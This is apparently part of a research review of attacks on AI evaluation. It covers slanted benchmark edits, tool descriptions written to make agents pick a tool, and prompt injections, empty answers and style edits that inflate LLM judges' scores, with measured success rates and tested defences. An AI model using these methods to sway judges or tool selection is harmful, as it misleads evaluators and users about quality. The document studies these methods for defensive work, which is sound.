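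The clearest reversal was between the two Qwen models, where the larger one went from leading by 16 points to trailing by 4. Qwen2-7B also fell behind Mistral-7B, but Mistral itself lost 8 points, so those edits were only partly selective. Llama-3.2-3B overtook the 11B model by one point, or about three questions. Mistral was already the weakest of the three models in its comparison, so attacking it widened the gap without changing the ranking. The selective version of DeepWordBug, a method that alters individual characters, changed no rankings in the comparisons that used all the questions. The ordinary version changed one, lowering Qwen2-7B from 74% to 59%, below Llama-3.1-8B at 64%.

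Some of the other figures are hard to rely on. The largest reported drops, of up to 37 points, come from comparing accuracy on chemistry questions after the attack with accuracy on all subjects before it. Dubrovsky and colleagues also report two results for Qwen2-7B under the ordinary, non-selective BAE attack, 52% in one comparison and 69% in another.

They then tried paraphrasing whole sentences, which doesn't require access to the target's internal workings. A language model wrote five versions of each question, and the software favoured those that the target got wrong and that left the other models' answers unchanged. This lowered the score of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, from 81% to 75%. Training the paraphrasing model on its successes and failures for three rounds lowered the target's score to 71%, still higher than the other two models' scores.

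Raising a favoured model's score was harder. Dubrovsky and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 86%, but only by giving almost no weight to keeping the other models' scores stable, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64% to 48%. Most of Qwen's extra lead over Llama therefore came from the fall in Llama's score.

These results depend on the edited questions keeping their original meaning, because if an edit changes what a question asks, an answer marked wrong may be right. The software checked that each edited sentence was similar in meaning to the original and that replacement words played the same grammatical role, and it limited how much of the text could change. Dubrovsky and colleagues report no check by human readers.

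That gap matters because some of the edits put unusual words such as "altitude" into technical questions, or changed the label "Answer:" to "note". In one published paraphrase, a question asking for an example of "the use of a device" became one asking "which device" is an example, which may not fit the same answer options. The other models' correct answers are some evidence that the edited questions still made sense. But MMLU is old and public, as Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that has memorised a question may answer it correctly even when the wording is damaged. The results show that someone can tune a question's wording against a particular small model, but not that a careful reader would accept the new wording.

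### How an agent chooses a tool

An agent may have thousands of tools, too many for a model to conveniently read about for each request. Many agents therefore choose a tool in two steps, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. A retriever first compares the request with every tool's description, much as One-Eval does with benchmarks, and keeps the *k* tools with the most similar descriptions. A language model then reads the request and those tools' names and descriptions, and picks a tool.

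A tool's publisher usually writes its description. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the model receives a name, a description and a list of inputs. It cannot independently check whether the tool is as good as described.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, isolated the effect of a tool's description on whether a model uses it. They gave a model two tools with the same function and inputs, whose names differed only by a number at the end, and edited one description. They ran each case with the tools in both orders because order strongly affects the choice. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80% of cases and the tool listed second in 14%. Averaged over both orders, the rate for each tool was 47%.

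Faghih and colleagues found that adding one sentence to a tool's description, claiming that the tool was superior and should be given priority, raised correct use of the edited tool to 78% and lowered correct use of the original to 11%. When they combined several kinds of edit, including claims about popularity and maintenance, the rates were 76% and 6%. Neutral changes, such as adding a translation of the description, left use of the two tools close to even, so the number in the tool's name can't explain the large effects.

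The user would have had little reason to notice. Both tools worked equally well, so GPT-4.1 still completed about 81% of the tasks. The effect of a claim also varied by model. When the description said the tool was actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used it more than four times as often as the original, but Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often. Claims that the tool was superior increased its use by all ten models tested.

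### Attacks that improve the description automatically

A publisher can also use a language model to write a tool's name and description. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model propose both, told it how often agents chose the tool, and let it try again for up to ten rounds. They used ten tasks with five suitable tools each, so an agent without preferences would choose each tool about 20% of the time. For each tool, they measured the agent's choices on 100 requests.

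They also tested a defence in which the agent's model rewrites every description in neutral language before choosing. The last column shows the results when the attacker optimised against that defence.

| Agent's model | No attack | Attack | Attack with neutral rewriting | Attack adapted to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
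| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

The attack figures average the best round for each tool, so luck inflates them somewhat, as it does when researchers publish only their best result. With 100 requests, picking the best of ten equally good, independent attempts would raise the score by less than 8 points. That could explain a good part of Llama's rise but very little of DeepSeek's.

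Neutral rewriting helped every model but left most of them well above 20%. One likely reason is that it changed the tools' descriptions but not their names. Sneh and colleagues found that changing only the number at the end of a tool's name could strongly affect how often a model chose it. During the experiments, Gemini tried copying competitors' names when its own attempts failed, until the software rejected the duplicates.

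These attackers could see the competing tools and how often agents chose the attackers' own tools. Sneh and colleagues report that attackers who couldn't see the competing tools or users' requests still achieved a selection rate of around 60%, compared with about 80% for those with full knowledge.

Shi and colleagues' ToolHijacker attack assumes even less access. The attacker cannot see the retriever, the model that chooses a tool, the other tools or the users' requests, so they develop the attack on their own mock-up of the system. The tool's description has two parts because the agent selects a tool in two steps. The first part summarises the kind of request the attacker wants to capture, so that the retriever shortlists the tool. The second is written to make the model choose it from that shortlist.

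In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the full description succeeded 99% of the time. The retrieval part alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but the model picked it only 5% of the time. The persuasive part alone succeeded 63% of the time, mainly because the retriever often left the tool off the shortlist. Across 14 tasks and eight models, average success on each collection of tools ranged from 70% to 100%. Even in a collection of 9,650 genuine tools, a single added description reached the top five for at least 95% of requests.

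Shi and colleagues tested five defences and judged all of them insufficient. Two used models trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, and the attack still succeeded 87% to almost 100% of the time. A third looked for hidden instructions by checking whether the text stopped a model from carrying out a simple known task, and it caught nothing. The other two measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. The better of these caught only six of 28 malicious descriptions.

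*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) describes an attack called TSA that aims to look more natural. It starts with a genuine tool's description and repeatedly rewrites it, using examples of earlier successes and failures. Dai and colleagues optimised the descriptions against Llama-3.3-70B and then tried them on other models. GPT-5 chose the malicious tool in up to 92% of cases. An exact copy of the genuine description would presumably be chosen about half the time, so the fair baseline is 50%.

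The attack worked somewhat less well when the model had more tools to choose from. On Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate on one benchmark fell from 89% with 10 tools to 80% with 20. None of the five detectors that Dai and colleagues tried flagged more than 4.25% of TSA's descriptions, but one detector based on a language model flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's. Detection can therefore work against blunt wording, but it seems to offer much less protection against an attacker who rewrites the text until it sounds ordinary.

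### From choosing tools to choosing benchmarks

None of the studies described so far tested an agent that chooses benchmarks. There is reason to expect a similar weakness because the software chooses in a similar way, though some steps are more similar than others.

The parallel is closest for retrieval. ToolHijacker gets past the retriever with a tool description that describes the requests it is meant to match, and a benchmark's publisher could write one just as easily. One-Eval's main protection is that it searches its own gallery first. It would probably find enough benchmarks there for a request about general knowledge, but for a request about veterinary radiology it would probably have to search the Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can publish a dataset.

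A misleading name might also help someone manipulate an evaluation. When One-Eval has no stored settings for a benchmark, it first tries to load a dataset from the Hub under the name it has. If that fails, according to Shen and colleagues, it searches for candidates and picks the best match, using clues such as the end of the name and similarity in meaning. Someone could publish an altered copy of a benchmark under a name close to the original's, but it is unknown whether One-Eval would pick the copy.

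The evidence is weaker for the second step. In the tool experiments, a model read a few descriptions and usually picked one tool. One-Eval instead builds a set of benchmarks. It scores how well each one fits the request, checks that the data will load, and limits cost and overlap. Persuasive wording may have less effect on this process, but a publisher who only wants a benchmark included in the plan doesn't need to displace all the others.

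The tools in these experiments were also close substitutes for each other, so a small influence was enough to change the model's choice. Benchmarks are often less interchangeable. A model has probably read a great deal about MMLU during training, which might make it prefer MMLU to an unknown dataset with an impressive description. It might also make the model trust an unknown dataset that claims to be an improved MMLU. The tool experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

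Even if an attacker got a benchmark selected, the final score would change only if its questions favoured one model. Suppose a plan has five equally weighted benchmarks, and edits to one of them lower a model's score by 16 points, as they did for Qwen2-7B in the comparison with its smaller version. The model's average falls by 16/5, or 3.2 points, which is enough to change a close ranking. But the attacker has to get the benchmark into the plan and also write questions that lower the intended model's score.

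I therefore expect descriptions to influence benchmark choice, especially for unusual topics, but a selection rate of 80% or 90% for tools is only weak evidence of the rate for benchmarks.

Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct experiment by listing the same dataset under two descriptions in a private catalogue, sending the agent a hundred requests, and counting how often it includes each version in its plan.

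### Registries, fixed versions and human approval

An agent that reads only an approved list of benchmarks cannot be drawn to an unlisted one by its description. None of the tool studies tested such a list as a defence, and its value would depend on how benchmarks get onto it. One-Eval's gallery has only technical entry criteria, and Dai and colleagues note that several public MCP catalogues accept tools from third parties. A stricter list would leave out many new and specialised benchmarks, the kind One-Eval searches the Hub to find.

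Pinning a dataset means fixing the exact version an evaluation uses, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. A fingerprint of the original MMLU questions would expose all the edits that Dubrovsky and colleagues made, however natural they looked. This follows from how fingerprints work, but none of these studies tested it in an evaluation. Pinning cannot help if the first version was already slanted.

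One-Eval saves each dataset's identity and the location of its downloaded copy, which makes a run easier to inspect. But a publisher can change a dataset's files and keep its name, so evaluators need to keep the downloaded copy or record its fingerprint.

Someone other than the publisher could also write the descriptions. Sneh and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had a model rewrite descriptions neutrally, which reduced the attack's effect but did not stop it. This was a weak version of the idea because the model worked from the publisher's own claims and could repeat them in calmer language. An independent writer could instead describe a benchmark from its questions. Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents records of how tools have performed for other users, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system, but they did not test this. For benchmarks, the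 equivalent might be a record of known errors and past results.

Researchers have tested human approval only indirectly. Dai and colleagues showed people six tool descriptions, one genuine and five from different attacks, and asked them to rank these from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The average rank was 4.03 for genuine descriptions, 4.00 for TSA's and 2.68 for ToolHijacker's. People noticed ToolHijacker's blunt wording but found TSA's descriptions about as innocent as the genuine ones. They were looking for suspicious text, which a user approving an evaluation plan may not be doing.

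Besides a description, One-Eval gives users a short reason for each benchmark, such as how well its subject matches the request. If that reason comes from the publisher's description, however, it repeats the same claims. Showing a random sample of questions, the publisher's name and the dataset's fingerprint would give users independent information to check. Their approval should also apply only to the version they were shown because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an MCP tool's description can change after a user has approved the tool.

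## Experiments that manipulate a judge through the submitted answer

Everyone who enters an evaluation submits answers, while few people can edit a benchmark's questions or publish a tool that an agent might choose. A judge model reads the submitted text together with its own instructions, and nothing firmly separates the two. In experiments on this weakness, the attacker controls only the submitted text and cannot tamper with the judge's training or rubric. Some attackers have a copy of the judge and can calculate how each word affects the verdict, while others see only the scores. Some get no feedback and reuse text that worked on a different model.

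*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its software, RobustJudge, includes 15 attacks, seven defences and 12 judges on eight tasks, including translation, coding and mathematics. Several of the attacks date from 2024, so the comparison also shows how well they work on judges other than their original targets.

Its success rates need some care. In pointwise judging, an attack succeeds if

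(*s*′ − *s*)/10 − (*Q*′ − *Q*) > 0

where *s* and *s*′ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and *Q* and *Q*′ are an automatic measure of the text's quality, between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge's score stays at 7 while the measured quality falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.1, so the attack succeeds even though the score hasn't moved. This is defensible, because a good judge would have marked the worse answer down. But any excess above zero counts, so a success rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of bad answers got good marks.

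### Phrases that work on any answer

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales looked for short phrases that would raise the score of almost any answer when added to it. They built each phrase on a small model, adding whichever word raised scores most at each step, and then tried the phrases on other judges. The phrases sharply raised pointwise scores, which rate each answer on its own. An attacker doesn't need access to the target judge and can use the same phrase for every question.

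The phrases had much less effect in RobustJudge. On translation, they changed the average score of five open judges by between −0.1 and +0.5 points out of ten. This is weak evidence that newer judges are immune, because Li and colleagues used a fixed phrase instead of searching for a new one. It suggests that an old phrase may have little effect on a different judge.

The table gives the range across the same five judges for several attacks on 30 translations. In pairwise judging, an attack succeeds when the judge fails to choose the reference translation, and results are averaged over both orders of the two translations.

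| Attack | Pointwise success | Pairwise success |
|---|---|---|
| Universal phrase | 7–57% | 3–35% |
| Ending optimised by gradients | 10–43% | 0–13% |
| Null-model answer | 17–80% | 0–27% |
| "Empty" attack | 87–100% | 0–20% |
| Several injection techniques combined | 90–100% | 3–72% |

Li and colleagues attribute the lower pairwise rates to the second answer, which gives the judge a stable comparison for the manipulated one. A pointwise judge has no example of what deserves a 7, so a small manipulation can change the score. A universal phrase is also chosen to raise a score, and in a pairwise comparison it has to outweigh the real difference between the two answers, regardless of their order.

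Some of the gap between pointwise and pairwise results comes from how the experiment counts success. Suppose a phrase raises an answer's score from 5 to 6 and the reference answer deserves an 8. The phrase has the same effect on the judge under both methods, but the attack succeeds in pointwise judging, where the score only has to rise, and fails in pairwise judging, where the answer has to beat the reference.

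The pairwise advantage also varied by task. When judging generated code under the combined attack, Mistral-7B never chose the reference and Llama-3.1-8B failed to choose it 87.5% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges rejected the reference when there was no attack, since they may have favored the generated code anyway.

### Text optimised on the judge itself

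An attacker with a copy of the judge can do more than try phrases and look at the scores. JudgeDeceiver, which some of the researchers behind ToolHijacker published in 2024, optimises the injected text directly. In simplified form, it looks for the added text *t* that maximises

*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*v* | *q*, *a* + *t*, *b*)

Here *v* is the verdict the attacker wants, *q* is the question, *a* is the attacker's answer, *b* is a competing answer and θ is the judge's parameters. The gradient estimates how much each possible word substitution would change the probability of *v*. The software tries promising substitutions, keeps the best and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The attacker normally can't see the competing answer, so the text has to work against answers it wasn't optimised on.

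*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested JudgeDeceiver on three newer models with about eight billion parameters each. The attack gained nothing on any of them after 25 steps. After 600 steps, it gained 1.0 point on Llama-3-8B and 2.0 on Qwen3-8B, but still nothing on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Yang and colleagues explain that JudgeDeceiver optimises the first words of the judge's response. In a reasoning model, those words begin the reasoning and do not contain the verdict. An attacker could presumably change the target, although the judge might then reach a different conclusion each time it reasons. Reasoning did not protect the judge from all manipulation, because the same model gave almost two extra points to answers with altered style.

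### Answers with no content

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that model judges can rate an irrelevant response above a real answer. A "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question achieved high scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, two benchmarks that used model judges.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has its judge compare two answers, but this did not protect it from the constant response. The response imitated the layout of the judge's prompt to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and its design accounted for whether it would appear first or second. A second answer helps only if the judge can tell where each answer begins and ends, and submitted text may prevent that.

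The "Empty" attack in the table, which judging by its name submits nothing of substance, raised pointwise scores by an average of 4.5 to 6.3 points out of ten. In pairwise judging it succeeded at most 20% of the time. Pairwise judging therefore seems to protect well against an answer that is merely empty, but much less well against one designed to disrupt the comparison.

The null-model response was much less effective in RobustJudge's pairwise translation test, where it succeeded at most 27% of the time. The response was designed around particular prompts and Li and colleagues used different ones, so their finding is consistent with the 2024 result. But the original win rates are a poor guide to how well the same response would work elsewhere.

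Yang and colleagues also tested it on five larger judges, along with two other attacks and their own method, BITE. A fake completion is text that makes the judge's task look already finished. PAIR has a language model repeatedly rewrite the text, using the judge's scores as feedback. The figures are average gains in score.

| Judge | Null-model answer | Fake completion | PAIR | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
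| Qwen3-235B | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| o3-mini | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.36 |

These averages appear to combine nine-point scores with pairwise verdicts on narrower scales, so they are better for comparing attacks than for measuring any one of them. But the comparison favours PAIR and BITE, which had 25 attempts per question, while the null-model answer and the fake completion had one. Still, simple injections raised the scores given by all five judges. The judges are newer than most of those in RobustJudge but no longer the latest models, and the results may not hold for their successors.

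### Changes of style

BITE starts with a good answer and searches for changes in presentation that the judge rewards, without needing to give the judge an instruction. It can make the answer longer or more cheerful, add Markdown formatting or an emoji, convert it to a structured data format, insert an irrelevant detail, cite an authority or claim that other people approve of it.

The attacker sees only the judge's scores. In each of 25 rounds, BITE takes an answer from a pool of the three best so far, picks one of the eight edits and has a small language model apply it. The judge scores the result, which goes into the pool if it's good enough. To choose edit *b* for an answer described by the vector *x*, BITE looks for the largest value of

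*x*·θ<sub>b</sub> + α√(*x*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sub>b</sub><sup>−1</sup>*x*)

The first term predicts how much the edit will raise the score, based on earlier results. The second is a bonus for edits that BITE has little data on, and α sets the size of the bonus.

The rule is easier to follow if every answer has the same description, *x* = 1. After *n* tries of an edit, the predicted gain is the total gain so far divided by *n* + 1, and the bonus is α/√(*n* + 1). If α = 1 and three tries of the emoji edit have gained 1.2 points in total, that edit gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. An edit that BITE has never tried gets 0 + 1 = 1, so BITE tries it next.

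BITE succeeded in at least 65% of cases on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Success meant a gain of at least one point in pointwise judging or a changed verdict in pairwise judging. Yang and colleagues summarise the gains as one to two points on a nine-point scale, though some average gains were larger. For example, pointwise scores on AlpacaEval rose from 6.35 to 8.55.

The manipulation also worked on pairwise judging. On AlpacaEval, it raised the average verdict from −0.83 to 0.27, on a scale where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win. If there were no ties, the answers' win rate rose from 9% to 63%.

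On AlpacaEval, BITE raised scores by 2.85 points on factual questions and 1.85 on subjective ones. Yang and colleagues had expected factual questions to be a harder test, since style should matter less when an answer is right or wrong. The factual answers may have started with lower scores and had more room to rise, but scores based only on correctness should not have risen this much.

BITE's learning rule contributed less than the edits themselves. On AlpacaEval's factual questions, choosing edits at random succeeded 94.8% of the time in pointwise judging, against 96.0% for BITE. With 25 rounds and eight edits, BITE can try each edit only about three times per question, so it has little chance to learn which ones work best. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much BITE loses by not always choosing the best edit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that bound is in the thousands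 of points for 25 rounds, which is too large to be a useful guarantee for an attack this short.

Luck may account for some of the gain too. The main comparison tracks the highest score over 25 rounds, so it benefits from random variation in the judge's scores, much as a developer benefits from publishing the best of many variants. A fairer baseline also runs for 25 rounds but uses only general rewrites. It gained 1.86 points on AlpacaEval's factual questions, so about one point of the main method's gain can be attributed to the special edits.

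Some of the eight edits change more than style. The authority edit adds a made-up book citation, and the edit that claims approval may refer to favourable verdicts from earlier evaluators. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate whether each edit kept the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, longer text and structured data scored 1.00 and the authority edit scored 0.72. A judge that rewards an invented source has failed to check a claim, which is a different problem from a bias towards longer answers, and fixing it may require looking the source up.

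The most effective edits varied by judge. Longer answers and italics raised scores from all five judges, but special characters raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Answers optimised for one judge often failed on another. An attacker therefore gains a lot from querying the judge that will decide the result, and limiting those queries makes the attack harder.

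Yang and colleagues also applied BITE to automated peer review. According to the detailed description of the set-up, they edited a generated review and had the judge score the edited review. Scores rose by between 0.24 points for o3-mini and 2.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This shows that the judges' weakness extends to academic writing, but the experiment didn't directly test whether an author could improve a paper's score by editing the paper.

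### The choice of judge, prompt and platform

RobustJudge found that attacks succeeded at similar rates against some very different judges. Across seven attacks, the average pointwise success rate was 69.0% against JudgeLM-13B (a model trained for judging), 71.3% against GPT-4o and 75.2% against DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues recommend JudgeLM-13B as a robust open judge, but an attack success rate about two points below GPT-4o's is little reason to prefer it. The judges differed more in how far the attacks moved their scores. After adjustment for text quality, the average shift was 5.6 points out of ten for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for GPT-4o.

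In some cases, success depended on the task. Against four small judges, the combined attack succeeded on 90% to 100% of translations but on 36% to 86% of questions that tested knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that judges can assess translations by surface features such as fluency, which are easy to manipulate, while knowledge questions require them to check facts. Even so, the attack succeeded on 86% of the knowledge questions against each of OpenChat-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B.

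The wording of the judge's prompt had a larger and less predictable effect. Li and colleagues compared three existing templates on translation and then built their own. They split a template into six parts, including the judge's role, the criteria and whether the judge must write its own answer first. The software changed one part at a time, kept the version that worked best and moved on to the next. It ran on OpenChat-3.5 with one language pair and one attack, the fake completion.

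The table shows the average success rate of three attacks, so lower is better.

| Template | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11% | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| Arena-Hard | 2% | 15% | 62% | 1% |
| Google Vertex | 3% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| Optimised | 6% | 4% | 18% | 1% |

No existing template was best for every judge. Arena-Hard stopped almost all the attacks on Llama but was the worst choice for Mistral. The optimised template had the lowest average across the four judges, about 7%, and it also worked on two attacks that weren't used to design it. It did worse than Arena-Hard and Google Vertex on OpenChat, even though OpenChat was the judge used to optimise it. The attacks weren't adapted to the new template, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker learns its wording and adjusts.

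Li and colleagues then tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. They did not know its defences and could only submit text and see the scores. The usual attacks barely worked. In a set of examples based on a poor answer, seven attacks all left the overall score at 2.0.

Li and colleagues then combined text optimised with PAIR with a long, irrelevant ending, and the score rose to 8.0. A more expensive version of the service withstood longer endings, but its scores also rose sharply once the ending approached 2,000 characters. They reported the problem to Alibaba before publishing. The published examples are too few to estimate how often the attack would work, but they show that an attacker who fails with known methods may succeed by combining them.

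### Injections in other languages

Judges also help test search engines by deciding whether a passage is relevant to a query. Whoever publishes the passage controls text the judge reads. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text in another language could raise the judge's rating.

Researchers added text in eight languages, including English, Arabic, Russian, Swahili and Thai, to passages that people had already rated for relevance. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B then judged the passages. The researchers counted a passage as a false positive if the judge rated it as more relevant than people had.

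| Added text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Instruction in Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| The search query, across the eight languages | 25–31% | 30–38% |

Vo and colleagues also give slightly lower rates for untouched passages, 19% and 23%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The large effects are still clear. An English instruction tripled GPT-OSS's false positives, while a Swahili one had no harmful effect. On Qwen3, a Russian instruction worked better than an English one. Testing a judge only in English could therefore miss its worst weakness.

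Adding the search query had a smaller effect, but this is harder to call an injection because a relevant passage may naturally contain the words of the query. A filter that looks for instructions would probably not remove them.

### Filters and rewriting

The simplest filters look for strange text. Perplexity should be high when an attacker has added a string of odd words. In RobustJudge, a perplexity filter caught 53% of attacks on average, but the published rates imply that it also flagged 17 of 30 honest answers, so it was no better than guessing. A filter that calculated perplexity in short windows caught 62% of attacks and flagged 18 of the 30 honest answers.

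Asking a language model whether the text contained an attack worked better. It caught 65% of attacks but also flagged ten of the 30 honest answers. That false alarm rate would make it unusable as an automatic filter in a real evaluation, where most answers are probably honest. It also caught only four of 30 examples from AdvEval, an attack that repeatedly rewrites answers to widen the gap between the judge's score and another measure of quality. None of these attackers adapted to the filters.

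Yang and colleagues tried a different detector, which OpenAI had designed to find prompt injections. It flagged all the ordinary injections and none of BITE's answers, even though BITE hadn't been adjusted to avoid it. BITE's answers were outside what the detector was designed to find, so a better injection detector might still not flag a longer answer with more italics.

Retokenization randomly splits some of the text's tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into smaller pieces before the judge reads them. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. On OpenChat, it reduced the average success rate of the 15 attacks from about 60% to 17%, but the combined attack still succeeded every time and the "Empty" attack 90% of the time. Three other defences, which marked the answer's boundaries, repeated the judge's instructions or warned it about manipulation,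 left the average at 61% to 63%.

The 0% success rate with retokenization may overstate how well the defence works. For the simplest injection, the success rate was 73% with marked boundaries, yet the judge's average score changed by similar amounts under the two defences, about −0.6 points out of ten with retokenization and −0.7 with marked boundaries. Most of the difference in success rates therefore seems to come from the adjustment for text quality and not from the judge's scores. Li and colleagues also warn that splitting words can harm the assessment of honest answers. As with the filters, they did not let the attacker adapt to the defence.

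Yang and colleagues tested style control, a statistical correction that estimates how much features such as length and headings contribute to each score and subtracts that amount. It barely changed BITE's average pointwise score on AlpacaEval, which went from 8.55 to 8.57. A more flexible version lowered the score only to 8.48. The researchers applied both corrections to scores BITE had already obtained, so BITE could not adapt to them.

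Rewriting every answer in a plain style was much more effective. BITE's lead over the original answers fell from 2.2 points to about 0.4 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.4 to less than 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Rewriting also lowered the honest answers' scores on Arena-Hard by 0.6 points, perhaps because it removed useful structure. It may be acceptable for a short factual answer, but it could damage a proof or a program. Yang and colleagues appear to have rewritten finished answers, without letting BITE learn which edits survive rewriting.

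Their test of varied prompts did let the attacker adapt. In every round, the judge used one of three prompt wordings chosen at random, and BITE learned from the resulting scores. This defence is easy to apply, and it reduced the attack's average gain from 3.1 points to 1.8. The remaining 1.8 points are more informative than a figure from an attack that couldn't adapt to the change.

Vo and colleagues also tested a defence called PromptArmor, in which a language model finds and removes injected text before the judge sees it. PromptArmor removed most instructions in every language but often left search queries in place. When they told it to look for queries as well, it removed nearly all exact copies of them. They responded with reworded queries and natural-sounding text that was related to the query but didn't answer it.

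With the filter in place, these adapted attacks produced false positive rates of 18% to 24% on GPT-OSS and 27% to 35% on Qwen3, depending on the language and the type of text. The GPT-OSS rates are close to the 22% for untouched passages, so the evidence that the attacks worked there is weak. On Qwen3, the natural-sounding text still raised the rate by up to nine percentage points. The filter may have caused some of this increase, because it sometimes removed legitimate parts of a passage. Vo and colleagues do not report results for untouched passages run through the filter, which would have separated the two effects.

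### Checking the answer against a false reference

When a correct answer is known, an evaluator can test whether the judge is using it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) ask the judge to assess each submission twice, first with the correct reference answer and then with a false one, such as "penguin" for a question about a city.

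An honest correct answer should pass the first check and fail the second. If a submission passes both, the judge's verdict probably doesn't depend on the reference, and the software reports an attack. Liu and colleagues call this a blind attack, in which the verdict on a given question and submission is independent of the correct answer. Blind attacks are a natural choice for cheats, because someone who knew the correct answer could just submit it.

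Their test attack rephrased the question and submitted it as the answer. They used 600 questions from six datasets, and each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The table shows how many of the 600 submissions each judge accepted as correct with the first check alone and with both checks.

| Judge | Attacks accepted, one check → two | Correct answers accepted, one check → two |
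|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 → 1 | 591 → 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 → 2 | 587 → 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 → 1 | 586 → 571 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 481 → 15 | 585 → 555 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 → 127 | 541 → 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 → 265 | 534 → 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 → 33 | 536 → 121 |

The second check worked extremely well with o1 and the two GPT-4o models, and rejected few or no correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted few attacks but also rejected most correct answers, so the low number of accepted attacks does not mean the check worked.

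The prompt accounts for much of the high failure rate without the second check. It told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which a rephrased question does. o1 accepted almost every attack and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted fewer, perhaps because o1, the stronger model, followed the badly worded instruction more closely. A judge asked whether the submission stated the reference answer would probably have rejected many of these attacks without a second check. Liu and colleagues chose this attack because they had found in early experiments that recent models were fairly resistant to direct injections.

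The second prompt was also written with rephrased questions in mind, and the attack wasn't adapted to it. An attacker who knew about the second check might write text that leads the judge to accept any plausible reference and reject an absurd one. The false reference should therefore be believable, such as another city of similar size. A submission that lists several possible answers also doesn't meet the definition of a blind attack, because the judge may accept it only when the list includes the correct one.

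The method needs a reference answer, so it applies to fewer tasks than the filters and cannot help a judge decide which of two essays is better. Where references exist, it takes one extra call to the judge and directly tests whether the verdict depends on the right thing.

### Committees of different judges

To manipulate a committee of judges, an attacker must fool a majority of them instead of one. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), Maloyan attacked judges with text produced by an evolutionary search. Without access to the judge's parameters, the search changes individual tokens, paraphrases whole passages and keeps the versions that work best. The attack succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B. Replacing that judge with a majority vote of seven different models reduced the rate to 19.3%.

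The number of judges can't explain this improvement. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges 73.8% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least four is

Σ<sub>k=4</sub><sup>7</sup> C(7, *k*) · 0.738<sup>*k*</sup> · 0.262<sup>7−*k*</sup> ≈ 92%

A committee of equally weak judges would therefore do worse than any one of them. If the attack fooled each judge independently 35% of the time, it would fool the majority about 20% of the time, which is close to Maloyan's result. Maloyan likewise attributes the gain for Gemma to the variety of models on the committee, since Gemma alone doesn't meet the condition under which adding similar judges helps.

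The calculation also depends on the judges making independent errors. Maloyan found that attacks transferred between open models in up to 62.6% of cases, so a text that fools one judge may well fool several. Yang and colleagues found much less transfer for BITE, whose edits exploit the preferences of a particular judge. A mixed committee should therefore defend better against stylistic edits tailored to one judge than against an injection that works on many models. Voting would not remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

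It is unclear from Maloyan's abstract whether the attacker could optimise the text against the whole committee. If the 19.3% comes from text optimised only against Gemma, it mainly measures how well the attack transfers to other models, and an attacker who can see the committee's verdicts might do considerably better. An evaluator could make optimising against the committee harder by drawing its members at random from a larger pool for each answer and keeping individual verdicts private until the evaluation is over.

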